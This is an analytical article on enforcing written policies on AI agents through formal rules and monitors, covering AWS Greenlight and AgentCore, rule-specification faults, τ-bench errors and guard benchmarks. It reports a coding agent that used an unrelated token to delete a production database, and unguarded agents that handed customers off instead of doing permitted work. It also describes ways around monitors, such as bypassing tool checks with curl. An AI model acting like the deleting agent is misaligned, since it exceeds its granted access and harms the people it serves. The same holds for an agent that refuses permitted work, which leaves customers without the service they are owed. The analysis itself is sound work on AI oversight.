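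The faulty translation with "eventually" would fail on the third trace. An airline can keep the traces and rerun them after every change to the rules.

People tend to think of the same few cases, so AWS's service can also generate tests. A solver derives a situation and its outcome from the rules, and a reviewer decides whether the outcome is right. If the reviewer disagrees, the error must be in the rules, because no model translated the test.

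Before activating the flown rule, an airline can also replay last month's cancellations to see which ones it would have blocked. In some of these, the agent might have correctly relied on the flight dates instead of calling `no_flown`. The airline can then change either the rule or the procedure. Replay is better at revealing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. A rule that accepts every insured reservation would block few past calls, and nobody would notice a problem unless someone had already marked the bad cancellations in the log.

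### Conflicts and rules that never apply

Some mistakes are visible in the rules alone, as with the contradictory conditions that a solver finds in Cedar. In the Ryanair study, automatic translation produced these two rules:

- operated ∧ ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund
- denied boarding ⇒ refund

When an airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then departs, the formal rules imply both that the passenger gets a refund and that they don't, so the solver reports that the situation is impossible. Airlines do turn passengers away, so at least one rule must be wrong. The Ryanair document begins with the general ban on refunds and lists the exceptions much later, and the translation omitted the connection between them.

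A rule can also be vacuous: every trace satisfies it because its condition never occurs. If a rule restricts `cancel_booking` but the tool's name is `cancel`, the agent can never break the rule, so a report of zero violations is no evidence that the agent cancels bookings correctly. A solver or a simple comparison with the list of tools can find this error. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions, conditions that can never occur, and requirements with more than one plausible reading. The system flagged two of 64 published requirements for dialysis equipment as redundant.

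These checks take little compute to run on every change. But the rule that accepts any insured reservation would pass them all, because it contradicts nothing and applies often.

### Reviewing the policy clause by clause

To find missing rules, someone has to start from the document. He and colleagues had a model draft the formulas and then inspected them by hand. They also checked, clause by clause, that every enforceable rule in each policy about a state-changing call had at least one formula. AWS announced a feature that makes this kind of review easier by linking each generated rule to its source passage (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026).

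For Soteria, this work took a few hours per benchmark, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the model's output:

| Benchmark | Formulas |
|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 24 |
| τ²-bench retail | 33 |
| Toolathlon (selected tasks) | 41 |

That is little work for rules that an agent can use thousands of times. However, while auditing their experimental results, He and colleagues also corrected mis-encoded formulas and added missing ones. Specialists had missed these errors despite reviewing the rules carefully, even though the rule sets were small. Some of the faults that reviewers miss concern timing, scope or how a tool actually behaves, which are hard to spot by reading the rules.

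Larger policies need much more work. AWS's service turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. At five minutes a rule, one reviewer would need about 120 hours to read them all once, without checking how they interact. An and colleagues acknowledge that human review takes significant effort upfront, especially for large documents.

### Starting from possible harm

Hazard analysis can find rules that a clause-by-clause review would miss because the policy never mentions them. It starts from the outcomes that the organisation wants to avoid. Doshi and colleagues, who proposed labels for tool interfaces, recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts list the losses that matter, map who or what controls each action, and ask how each action could contribute to a loss. They then turn the answers into requirements and, where possible,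 into formal rules.

For the airline, the losses might include a customer stranded without a ticket and a refund that the airline didn't owe. The method asks four standard questions about each action, here about cancelling:

- **What if the agent doesn't cancel?** The customer may pay for a trip they gave up.
- **What if it does cancel?** A customer who is halfway through a trip may lose the flight home.
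- **What if it cancels too early, too late or in the wrong order?** It may cancel the old booking before it has secured a new one.
- **What if it stops too soon or goes on too long?** It may cancel the booking but never issue the refund, or cancel a second booking that the customer wanted to keep.

The analysis could also reveal the upgrade-then-cancel workaround that He and colleagues recorded. Asking how the airline could end up paying an undeserved refund gives analysts a reason to look for such workarounds, which checking each clause separately does not. The method depends on the analysts' knowledge and imagination, and they still have to check the resulting formulas in other ways.

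### AWS Greenlight

Greenlight, which AWS announced in preview on 1 December 2026, combines several of these checks. Pogorelec describes a loop:

1. A team chooses the source material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
2. Automated reasoning finds conflicts between rules and ways for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access.
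3. Before the team accepts a change, it can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block.
4. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to a sandbox, where the agent can't alter them.
5. The team later supplies records of the agent's activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval.

Delta Air Lines plans to use the service to verify that its agents follow the airline's policies.

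Much of what is new is in step 2. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson explaining that a solver works through every order in which the agent could call its tools and looks for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose the airline bars anyone who bought a basic economy ticket from cancelling it after 24 hours without insurance, but its other rules allow customers to upgrade to business class and to cancel business tickets. A search over call orders could find "upgrade, then cancel" before any agent tries it. The airline would first have to state the basic economy requirement, which its written policy doesn't do.

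In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) reports AWS's argument that, with a proof, a company needs to test each rule only once. That argument holds only while the rules, tools and assumptions stay the same, and Greenlight proposes new rules as the agent's work changes.

AWS documents many of the assumptions. According to Dickson:

- The analysis relies on what the tools report. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the error.
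- Greenlight doesn't know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call contains that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- Some questions have no conclusive answer.
- A permission check covers the gateway that the team names. It doesn't show that the agent can't reach another one.

The deeper objection is that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct. Dickson points out that many companies keep their policies in folders, in the heads of a few experienced employees, or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, adds that the security, legal, communications and finance departments first have to agree on the rules.

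The preview of blocked calls partly answers this objection, because it lets staff who can't read logic spot a wrong rule. The later updates give them another chance. But the model that drafts the rules can also copy mistakes from the log. If an airline's agents have routinely upgraded tickets in order to cancel them, the model may treat this as normal procedure and write a rule that permits it. Replaying the log won't reveal the mistake, because the new rule blocks none of those calls.

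## Specification errors that show up when the rules run

A rule can look correct to a reviewer who compares it with the clause it came from and still fail at the gateway, because its effect also depends on which events the gateway has recorded, whether calls overlap, and what the other rules permit. AWS's documentation for AgentCore contains both warnings about such faults and sample rules that have them. The samples show that even people who build a policy engine make these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are in companies' own rules.

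### Totals when calls overlap

Suppose a company caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000. The rule can add up the completed transfers, which Dogwood records as `response` events, and then add the transfer under review. If the agent attempts three $2,000 transfers one after another, the totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the gateway denies the third.

InfoQ recounts AWS's example of an agent that sends all three before any of them has finished. The table compares a cap on completed transfers with a cap on requested ones:

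| Transfer | Completed, plus this one | Decision | Requested, including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The fix is to sum `request` events. According to AWS, the gateway authorizes only one request per session at a time, but transfers can still exceed a cap that counts only completed ones, because the gateway can authorize the second transfer while the bank is still carrying out the first.

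When a rule sums requests, a transfer that the bank rejects still uses up part of the cap. AWS's documentation is less clear about transfers that the gateway itself denies. AWS states in its event schema that the gateway records a `request` event for each authorized request, but states in its guide to translating written policies that denied attempts also count towards a limit. Suppose the cap is $50,000 in 12 hours, and the agent asks for $60,000 when it meant $6,000. If denied requests count, the gateway refuses every other transfer in that session for 12 hours. If they don't, the agent can correct the amount and try again. A company should test this before relying on either reading.

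Single-use approvals have a similar gap. The refund rule that lets one approval cover one refund checks that no refund has completed since the approval:

| Time | Event | Completed refunds since approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | The supervisor approves a refund. | | |
| 10:05:00 | The agent requests the refund. | 0 | allow |
| 10:05:01 | The agent requests it again. | 0 | allow |
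| 10:05:03 | The tool pays both. | 2 | |

Matching requests instead of responses doesn't work here, because the refund under review would then count as having used the approval. A rule could instead forbid a refund when the requests for that reservation in the past hour outnumber the approvals. In the example, the second refund would be forbidden because there would be two requests and one approval. This rule sometimes refuses a refund that has a fresh approval, but it never lets one approval cover two refunds. It is probably better to have the refund tool mark the approval as used in the same database transaction as the payment.

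### Rules that match their own request

A cool-down rule that matches transfer requests denies every transfer, even the first of the day, because the history already includes the request under review. AWS fixes this by matching completed transfers instead, but then two transfers that the agent sends together both pass. A count limit handles both cases by forbidding a transfer when more than one transfer request has occurred within the past minute. The first transfer brings the count to one and passes, and the second brings it to two and is denied. The minute now starts when the agent requests a transfer rather than when the transfer completes, so a company with slow transfers may want a longer window.

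Limits can also be off by one step. AWS's sample budget forbids any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so it allows two transfers of 1,000 and denies the third. A policy of "at most 3,000" would allow the third. AWS advises authors to state the boundary exactly. A rule that blocks a call when the count is "at least three" stops the third call, while a rule that uses "more than three" allows it.

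### Denials, errors and late responses

Suppose an administrator adds the flown rule but forgets to permit the flown check itself:

| Call | Decision | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| `NoFlown("RES123")` | deny, because no rule permits it | error |
| `Cancel("RES123")` | deny, because no response exists | error |

The agent can repeat the check indefinitely and still be unable to cancel. AWS notes that the fix is to permit the check as well. This fault is at least easy to notice, because customers complain.

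A prerequisite that matches a `request` is instead too permissive. AWS's sample rule for ordering two tools accepts any earlier request, even if the call then failed. If the flown rule worked this way, the agent could cancel even if the check had crashed.

An AWS sample rule blocks transfers for three minutes after a denied balance lookup. Because the rule matches any `error` event, it also blocks transfers when the balance service times out. The fields AWS lists for an `error` event don't show whether the gateway denied the call or the tool failed, so a rule can't distinguish the two.

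The gateway also takes a short time after a call completes to record the response, and AWS tells developers to wait for it before sending a call that depends on it. If an agent sends the check and the cancellation back to back, the gateway may deny the cancellation even though the agent was entitled to make it.

### Checks on the wrong thing

AWS's sample chain requires a balance lookup, then a transaction history, then a transfer. It doesn't connect the three calls:

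| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| `get_account_balance` for customer 17 | allow |
| `get_transaction_history` for account A | allow |
| `transfer_funds` to account B | allow |

The transfer passes because the agent has looked up some history, although not the history of the account it is paying. Another of AWS's samples, for transfers after a balance lookup, contains the missing comparison:

`output.accountId: context.input.toAccount`

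With this line in the last link of the chain, the gateway would deny the transfer to account B. The comparison stops an agent from inventing an account number, but not from looking up an attacker's account and then paying it. It also doesn't restrict which account the money comes from.

In an August 2026 post about a private bank's trading agent, AWS gives a rule meant to prevent trades on another client's portfolio. If the client's profile lists port-8821, AWS expects the gateway to deny a trade on port-3347. But the published rule compares only the `profile_id` in the profile lookup and the trade call, so a trade on port-3347 passes if it has the right profile. The rule should compare the trade's portfolio with the portfolios the lookup returns.

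Several other rules in the post also miss their stated purpose:

| Requirement | What the published rule does |
|---|---|
| The agent needs a fresh market price before a trade. | It accepts a price for any security, including one the agent isn't trading. |
| Trades in one session may total at most $60,000. | It adds up a `cost` argument on price lookups instead of on trades. |
| Each large trade needs its own approval. | It accepts an approval for a different trade, and a small trade uses the approval up. |
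| The agent may not buy a security and then sell it at a loss. | It reads the profit from the agent's own call. |
| The agent may not trade after 15 minutes without the adviser. | It permits trades *unless* the adviser has interacted within 15 minutes. |

The last rule is backwards, and replacing `unless` with `when` fixes it. AWS printed the expected decisions beside the rule, which should allow a trade three minutes after the adviser's last interaction and deny one after 20 minutes. Running those two cases against the rule alone would have exposed the error.

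Automatic validation would catch few of these faults. Dogwood's compiler checks that every name in a rule exists, so it would reject the budget rule if price lookups have no `cost` argument. But it accepts a rule that compares the wrong two fields, as long as both exist.

### One permit is enough

Repairing these rules one at a time would still leave the bank exposed. Five of them are `permit` rules for the same trading tool, and the gateway allows a call if any `permit` covers it. Suppose the bank has corrected the 15-minute rule:

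| Event | Decision | Permit that applies |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser sends the agent a message. | | |
| The agent trades $1,000,000 without a price lookup or an approval. | allow | the 15-minute rule |

The approval rule causes a similar problem because it permits every trade under $25,000. An agent could make ten trades of $24,000 and reach four times the session's cap. AWS writes in its description of the request flow that a call proceeds if all policies permit it, which may explain why the rules were written this way. In fact, according to its documentation, one `permit` is enough unless a `forbid` applies.

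The repair is to permit the tool once and turn each requirement into a `forbid` with an exception. For the market price, assuming that both tools take a stock symbol:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"execute_trade",
  resource
)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30s
    AgentCore::Action::"get_market_price"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.stock_symbol: context.input.stock_symbol
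    }
};
```

A trade then has to meet every requirement, because failing any one triggers a `forbid`. A single `permit` that joins all the conditions with "and" would have the same effect, but AgentCore allows only three temporal operators per policy.

Testing each rule separately wouldn't reveal this fault, because each can give the right answers when no other rule is active. Cedar's solver can't analyse temporal conditions either. But an engineer could replace each condition with an unknown that is either true or false, as with a classifier's answer. For the bank's five permits, with the 15-minute rule corrected, this gives:

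allow = *profile* ∨ *price* ∨ *budget* ∨ (cost < 25,000 ∨ *approved*) ∨ *adviser*

A trade under $25,000 passes even if every unknown is false. A solver would find this immediately, without any information about the agent's history.

### Limits on a session

A caller who can choose session identifiers can get around a cap, but the bank's cap would fail even with honest callers. AWS combines the session identifier with the user's identity, so two advisers who work for the same client have separate histories. Each can trade $50,000 for the client without exceeding the $60,000 cap, for a total of $100,000.

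Rewriting the rule to add up trades by client doesn't help, because the gateway evaluates one session at a time. The total has to come from a component that handles every session, such as the bank's ledger or the trading service. AWS announced rate limiting in the gateway alongside temporal policies. This may work for limiting the number of calls, but that doesn't cap the amount of money traded.

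The written policy also has to specify who or what the limit applies to. "Three transfers per hour" could mean three by each caller or three from each account, and Dogwood can express both within a session.

AWS's pages contradict each other about what happens when a call arrives without a session identifier. The post about the bank says the gateway generates one, while the documentation says that it doesn't and that the request fails if the engine has temporal rules. Failing is much safer, because if each call without an identifier started a new session, every spending cap would count only the current call.

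### Spellings and units

The voucher rule from the discussion of Cedar permits vouchers of up to $200 unless the reason is "weather". If the agent enters "storm", the exception doesn't apply and the voucher passes. Adding "storm" to the exception would still let "snow" and any misspelling through. A better rule lists the reasons that justify a voucher, so that the gateway denies any other reason. Better still, the tool can accept only reasons from a fixed list, so that the agent can't make up a new one, though it can still choose the wrong one.

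Units cause the same kind of error with numbers. AWS translates a $2,500 limit on refunds as `context.input.amount <= 2500` and warns that the document and the tool must use the same unit. If the tool counts in cents, the limit is $25, and staff will soon notice. The reverse mismatch is more dangerous. If a limit of 250,000 was written for cents and a later version of the tool counts in dollars, the unchanged rule lets the agent refund up to $250,000.

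### When the trace is wrong about the world

A rule with none of these faults can still permit the wrong action if the trace is out of date. Suppose the flown check returns "true" at 10:00, the passenger boards at 10:30, and the agent cancels at 10:50. A rule that accepts any check from the past hour allows the cancellation.

A shorter window makes this less likely. AWS also has a pattern in which a permission lasts until an event invalidates it, but boarding happens at the airport and produces no event at the gateway. The cancellation tool would have to check the passenger's status again at the moment it cancels.

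A tool can also give a wrong answer. If the flown check reads a nightly copy of the database, it returns "true" for a trip that began this morning. The trace looks correct, so finding the error requires checking the tool against a second source, for example by regularly comparing a sample of its answers with the departure records.

Some actions never enter the trace. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer and co-author of the Dogwood release, describes external rules as a box around the agent. If the box limits each refund to the purchase price and allows one refund per order, a company can work out the largest possible refund without worrying about prompt injection. This is a strong argument for such rules if the box covers every way of paying the customer, but an agent that can also send vouchers can compensate the same customer twice. A Dogwood rule of "one refund per order" also holds only within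 one session and for at most 24 hours, so the refund tool should enforce that limit.

AgentCore's temporal rules cover only tool traffic that AWS's gateway routes, and they don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different AWS account or Region. If a request passes through a component that the customer runs, such as a Kubernetes cluster, the rules apply to the rest of the chain only if that component forwards a token that links the calls.

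### A production database deleted in one call

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how it happened. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

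On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had a rule about destructive actions. Crane prints the agent's explanation, which quotes an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the wording of the instruction matters because deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane reads the instruction as a ban on destructive actions in general, and whoever wrote it probably meant that, but a literal translation into logic would have allowed the deletion.

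A rule against deleting production volumes might have failed too. The request contained only an identifier, not the word "production", and the agent wrote in its explanation that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. A monitor would have had to look up the volume's environment.

Two simpler rules would have stopped the deletion:

- **A limit on the token.** PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. If it had permitted only those two operations, Railway would have refused `volumeDelete` by default, without anybody having to think of deletion.
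- **An approval for each deletion.** Whenever an agent deletes volume *v*, a person must previously have approved the deletion of *v*, through a channel the agent can't use.

PocketOS couldn't reasonably have written the first rule. Crane says the company didn't know the token could delete anything, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, but that the process of creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Most of those tokens limit access to a workspace, a project or an environment, so a token for production domains could presumably still have deleted a production volume.

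A rule at PocketOS's own gateway might not have helped either. The agent sent the request with `curl`, a general command for contacting servers, so a monitor that checked only named tools would have had no `volumeDelete` call to block. PocketOS could have run the agent in a sandbox without access to production credentials or Railway's servers. That is a reasonable precaution for an agent working in staging, and it doesn't require anyone to foresee this particular request.

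Railway, which hosted the database, was in the best position to write the rule and had already written a version of it. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once because automated scripts had always relied on immediate results. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. The delay works whatever the agent's reasons are, and it also protects against people deleting the wrong volume.

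The incident also included a wrong report from a tool. Railway keeps separate backups at another site, but the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab says Railway has fixed this too. The post also recommends Railway's newer server for agents, whose fixed set of tools supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only of an agent that uses the server, and the agent at PocketOS could have ignored it and used the token it found on disk.

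### Errors in τ-bench

Test suites for rule-following agents contain specification errors of their own. τ-bench compares the final state of its database with an answer key, and some of the keys break the written policy. Cuadron and colleagues give two examples:

| Written policy | Original answer key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| A customer may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. | The agent exchanges item 8069050545 for an identical one. | The agent exchanges it for item 3609437808. |
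| After a delay, the agent may issue a certificate only once it has changed or cancelled the reservation. | The agent issues a $150 certificate straight away. | The agent issues no certificate, because the customer wants neither a change nor a cancellation. |

Where the policy and the answer key conflicted, Cuadron and colleagues changed the key. Choi and colleagues used the same kinds of conflict to test PolicyBank, but they kept the key and treated the policy as incomplete.

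The choice of key affects how a monitor scores. A monitor that enforces the certificate rule blocks the $150 certificate. The original key counts this as a failed task, so an agent can lose points for having an accurate monitor. The corrected key counts it as a success.

Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The other 24 have known faults, including answer keys that include cancellations the policy forbids, wrong passenger details, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. Cuadron and colleagues also found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. In some retail tasks, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" although the account has several.

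In March 2026, Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, released a corrected version called τ³-bench. The project's description, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes for problems including wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and constraints that no agent could meet. Many of the fixes came from outside audits, nearly two years after the first release in June 2024. By then τ-bench was a standard test that many research groups had run and studied, so it had received far more scrutiny than an airline's private rule set gets.

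## What the rules cost in finished tasks, money and time

Faults in test suites matter for the third dispute, because most measurements of how rules affect finished tasks, money and time come from τ-bench and its successor. When a monitor blocks a call, it prevents a violation, but the agent may then give up, repeat the same call or pass the customer to a person. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports such a loss of finished tasks as a "verifier tax". The opposite view, held by He and colleagues, is that enforcement can help an agent finish, because steering it through the right steps reduces mistakes. They tested their system, Soteria, on 207 tasks.

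### What the scores measure

He et al. took tasks from two benchmarks, τ²-bench and Toolathlon. They used τ²-bench's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, in which a simulated customer reveals information over several turns, and the 43 of Toolathlon's 108 office and programming tasks that involve terminals, files and documents. Each Toolathlon task arrives as a single request.

The benchmark's own evaluator determines whether a task counts towards utility. Besides utility and conformance, the comparison needs to measure violation-free success, the share of tasks that count towards both.

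An unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 agent finished 32 of the 50 airline tasks (64 percent utility) but broke a rule in six of them, which left a violation-free success rate of 52 percent. It broke no rule in 41 tasks (82 percent conformance) but didn't reach the goal in 15 of those.

With AgentSpec as its guard, GPT-5.4-mini scored 93 percent for conformance on Toolathlon, but it finished only one of 43 tasks and broke a rule in that one.

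### Soteria and three simpler guards

Soteria combines a verified plan with a monitor. He and colleagues compared it with unguarded agents and three guards that have no plan. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails used the agent's own model to judge whether each proposed call followed the written policy. AgentSpec checked calls against its trigger-and-predicate rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked preconditions and invariants during the run. The table shows their results averaged over four models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each cell gives utility first and violation-free success second, in percent.

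| Guard | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 / 36 | 39 / 33 | 18 / 5 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 56 / 38 | 33 / 27 | 13 / 2 |
| AgentSpec | 57 / 42 | 36 / 30 | 15 / 3 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 54 / 37 | 32 / 28 | 16 / 2 |
| Soteria | 70 / 70 | 57 / 57 | 14 / 14 |

The loss in utility depends on the benchmark. The three simpler guards barely reduced utility on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, they lowered it by 4 to 7 points on average and also lowered violation-free success. Unguarded retail agents broke a rule in only about one task in eight, so the guards had little to prevent. In the worst case, Opus's retail utility fell from 53.5 to 35.1 percent with Agent Behavioral Contracts.

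Soteria more than made up for this loss in both customer-service domains. With Opus, utility rose from 64 to 88 percent on the airline tasks and from 53.5 to 90.4 percent on the retail tasks, and none of those runs broke a rule.

On Toolathlon, however, Soteria also reduced the number of tasks finished. Unguarded Opus finished 13 tasks (30.2 percent), but only 5 (11.6 percent) without a violation. With Soteria it finished 8 (18.6 percent), all without a violation. Whether three more clean tasks are worth five fewer finished ones depends on whether a company cares about every rule or only about the result.

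### Why 100 percent conformance says little

Soteria scored 100 percent for conformance with every model on every benchmark, almost entirely because of its design. The monitor blocks any call that would break one of 98 formulas, and the score counts violations of the same 98 formulas, so a lower score would mainly have indicated a fault in the monitor. If the authors forgot a rule, an agent can break it and still count as conforming. He and colleagues had to add formulas during their audit, which shows that rules can be missed.

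The two formulas that require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it are an exception, because blocking alone can't enforce them. The absence of violations of these formulas therefore supports planning in advance.

The comparison with the other guards is also uneven, because they didn't all receive the same rules:

| Guard | What it received |
|---|---|
| None | The written policy, in the agent's prompt |
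| NeMo Guardrails | The written policy, which the judging model read before each call |
| AgentSpec | The formulas, translated into AgentSpec's format |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | Not stated |

Only AgentSpec is known to have enforced a version of the rules used for scoring. On the airline tasks, two of the four models had lower conformance with Agent Behavioral Contracts than with no guard. The differences are only two or three tasks, but they suggest that the constraints in Agent Behavioral Contracts had little to do with the scoring rules.

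Some violations would also matter little to a customer. One airline formula requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check whether the flight has been flown before transferring the customer to a person. An agent breaks this rule if it looks up a booking to answer a baggage question and then transfers the customer without that check. On Toolathlon, one formula requires the agent to list a directory before writing any file, and another accepts either a listing or an earlier reading of the same file. An agent that does neither breaks both rules, so one omission can count as two violations.

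He and colleagues report that the main conformance failure on Toolathlon is writing without such checks. Many of the finished tasks that the violation-free score excludes probably still ended with a correct file. That makes Soteria's advantage on Toolathlon less impressive than its advantage on the airline tasks, where a typical violation is a cancellation without a check.

### Where Soteria's gain comes from

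Utility is better evidence than conformance because the benchmark's evaluator doesn't use the formulas. The gain could come from enforcing rules or from something else in Soteria. He et al. added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table cells again show utility and violation-free success, and one task is worth 2 points.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
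| No guard | 48 / 34 | 52 / 28 |
| Unverified plan | 54 / 44 | 58 / 32 |
| With verification | 56 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| With the library of sub-plans | 54 / 50 | 62 / 38 |
| With the monitor (full Soteria) | 60 / 60 | 62 / 62 |

An unverified plan accounts for about half of the gain in utility. Adding the monitor, the last step, left Gemini's utility at 62 percent and raised its violation-free success from 38 to 62 percent. For an agent that already has a good plan, blocking forbidden calls doesn't seem to reduce the number of finished tasks. But the experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the monitor alone would reduce that number.

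It also leaves out Opus, which gained the most. On the retail tasks, unguarded Opus made the expected state-changing call in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred 23 customers to a person. In one task it identified the customer, the order and the product in eleven calls, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. Soteria's plan specified the call, and the agent made it. Soteria helped here mostly by reducing excessive caution, which has little to do with enforcing rules.

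The other guards had nothing like Soteria's library of procedures. An unguarded agent with the same procedures in its prompt might close part of the gap. All the agents also ran at low reasoning effort where the model had such a setting, so the plan may substitute for longer reasoning by the model.

Soteria's advantage over AgentSpec shrank in repeated runs. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini reached 60 percent violation-free success on the airline tasks with Soteria and 50 percent with AgentSpec. Over five further runs, in which Soteria had three planning retries instead of eight, the averages were 50.8 and 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Both were well ahead of NeMo Guardrails at 37.6 percent and no guard at 35.2 percent. Soteria's higher score in the main experiment was due either to the extra retries or to luck.

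### Measurements of other systems

The clearest report of a small drop in completed tasks comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot. The rules stopped every hazardous action in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a loss of about one in fourteen of those it would otherwise have finished.

How many acceptable tasks a guard blocks depends on how precise its rules are. A model writing rules for a robot turned a vague instruction about not pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which also stops the robot from watering a plant.

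Agent-C, which checks calls while the model writes them, appears to raise "utility", which here counts only runs without a violation and so corresponds to violation-free success in the Soteria tables. The conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that average utility over airline and retail tasks rose from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5.

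This definition can hide a drop in finished tasks. On the airline tasks, unguarded Sonnet finished 42 percent without a violation and broke a rule in another 30 percent. It could therefore have finished anywhere from 42 to 72 percent in total, depending on how many of the rule-breaking runs reached the goal. With Agent-C, Sonnet finished 43.5 percent, so enforcement could have had any effect from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 28.5. On the retail tasks, the range for unguarded Sonnet is only 76.5 to 83.5 percent, and Agent-C's 80.5 percent falls inside it.

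The results for smaller models are more striking. On the retail tasks, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports these rates of violation-free success for Qwen3-32B:

| Guard | Violation-free success | Conformance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 38% |
| DynaGuard, a model trained to judge policies | 10% | 77% |
| AgentSpec | 37% | 84% |
| Agent-C | 53% | 100% |

DynaGuard doubled conformance but cut the number of clean, finished tasks by more than half, presumably by blocking a lot of legitimate work. Agent-C doubled the number of clean, finished tasks. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, with 39 percent versus 36 percent, so Agent-C's more expressive rule language didn't always produce better results.

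The test of MENTOR was fairer in one respect, because the benchmarks' own compliance evaluators scored it. Anand and colleagues had a model write MENTOR's rules from each manual, and they report the probability that an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task. On tasks adapted from τ²-bench, MENTOR raised this figure for GPT-5.4 mini from 34 to 61 percent in the airline domain and from 21 to 40 percent in retail. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 55 to 64 percent in airline and from 23 to 26 percent in retail, though the retail gain is within the margin of error. Requiring five successes is a strict standard, but these results look much weaker than 100 percent conformance.

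### Blocking, warning and pointing to the next step

Part of the disagreement comes from what happens after a block. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls, comparing two kinds of enforcement against a baseline with none. Under block-and-warn, the agent received a warning and could continue. The other kind ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

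Across the seven models, the average compliance score was 0.76 without enforcement, 0.85 with warnings and 0.75 when repeated violations ended the run. The contrast was clearest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 0.60, 0.87 and 0.53. Warnings also raised the share of correct answers by about 2 points on average. Agents rarely kept retrying a blocked call, so most could correct a mistake if they had the chance. Elkoussy and Perez didn't test blocking without an explanation, so their experiment is better evidence for the value of letting an agent continue than for the value of the warning's content.

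The best evidence that a guard can help an agent finish tasks comes from MENTOR, which advises the agent on its next call. With Gemma 4 on the retail tasks, the five-run success rate was 16 percent without a guard, 19 to 21 percent with three guards that give no such advice, and 40 percent with MENTOR. Anand and colleagues attribute much of the difference to agents repeatedly proposing blocked calls, but the guards also differ in other ways.

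Weaker models make more mistakes for a guard to correct, but stronger models can be better at using its help. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR raised Llama 3.1's score from 0 to 76 percent and Qwen3.6's only from 82 to 90 percent. In the experiment with warnings, two of the strongest models did slightly worse with enforcement than without it. On some tasks, though, Llama 3.1 couldn't act on MENTOR's written advice and improved only when MENTOR changed the probabilities of its next words. Opus, the strongest model in the Soteria comparison, benefited most from a plan.

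The number of rules probably matters less than what they require. Every rule of the form "do B before A" adds a call, and Toolathlon's 41 formulas contain many of these. But no study here varied the number of rules while keeping everything else fixed. One small result suggests that extra rules can be harmless. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail specification, it added checks that the handwritten version didn't have, and Qwen3-8B finished 42.1 percent of tasks with either version.

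### Money and time

Replanning at every turn makes Soteria more expensive on customer-service tasks. On Toolathlon it needs only one plan per task and saves money by avoiding wasted steps. Gemini, for example, wrote 62 files with Soteria and 281 without it. Dividing the cost per task by the rate of violation-free success gives a price for each clean result. For Opus, the figures from He and colleagues work out as follows:

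| Tasks | Unguarded, per task | Unguarded, per clean success | Soteria, per task | Soteria, per clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.61 | $0.80 | $0.90 |
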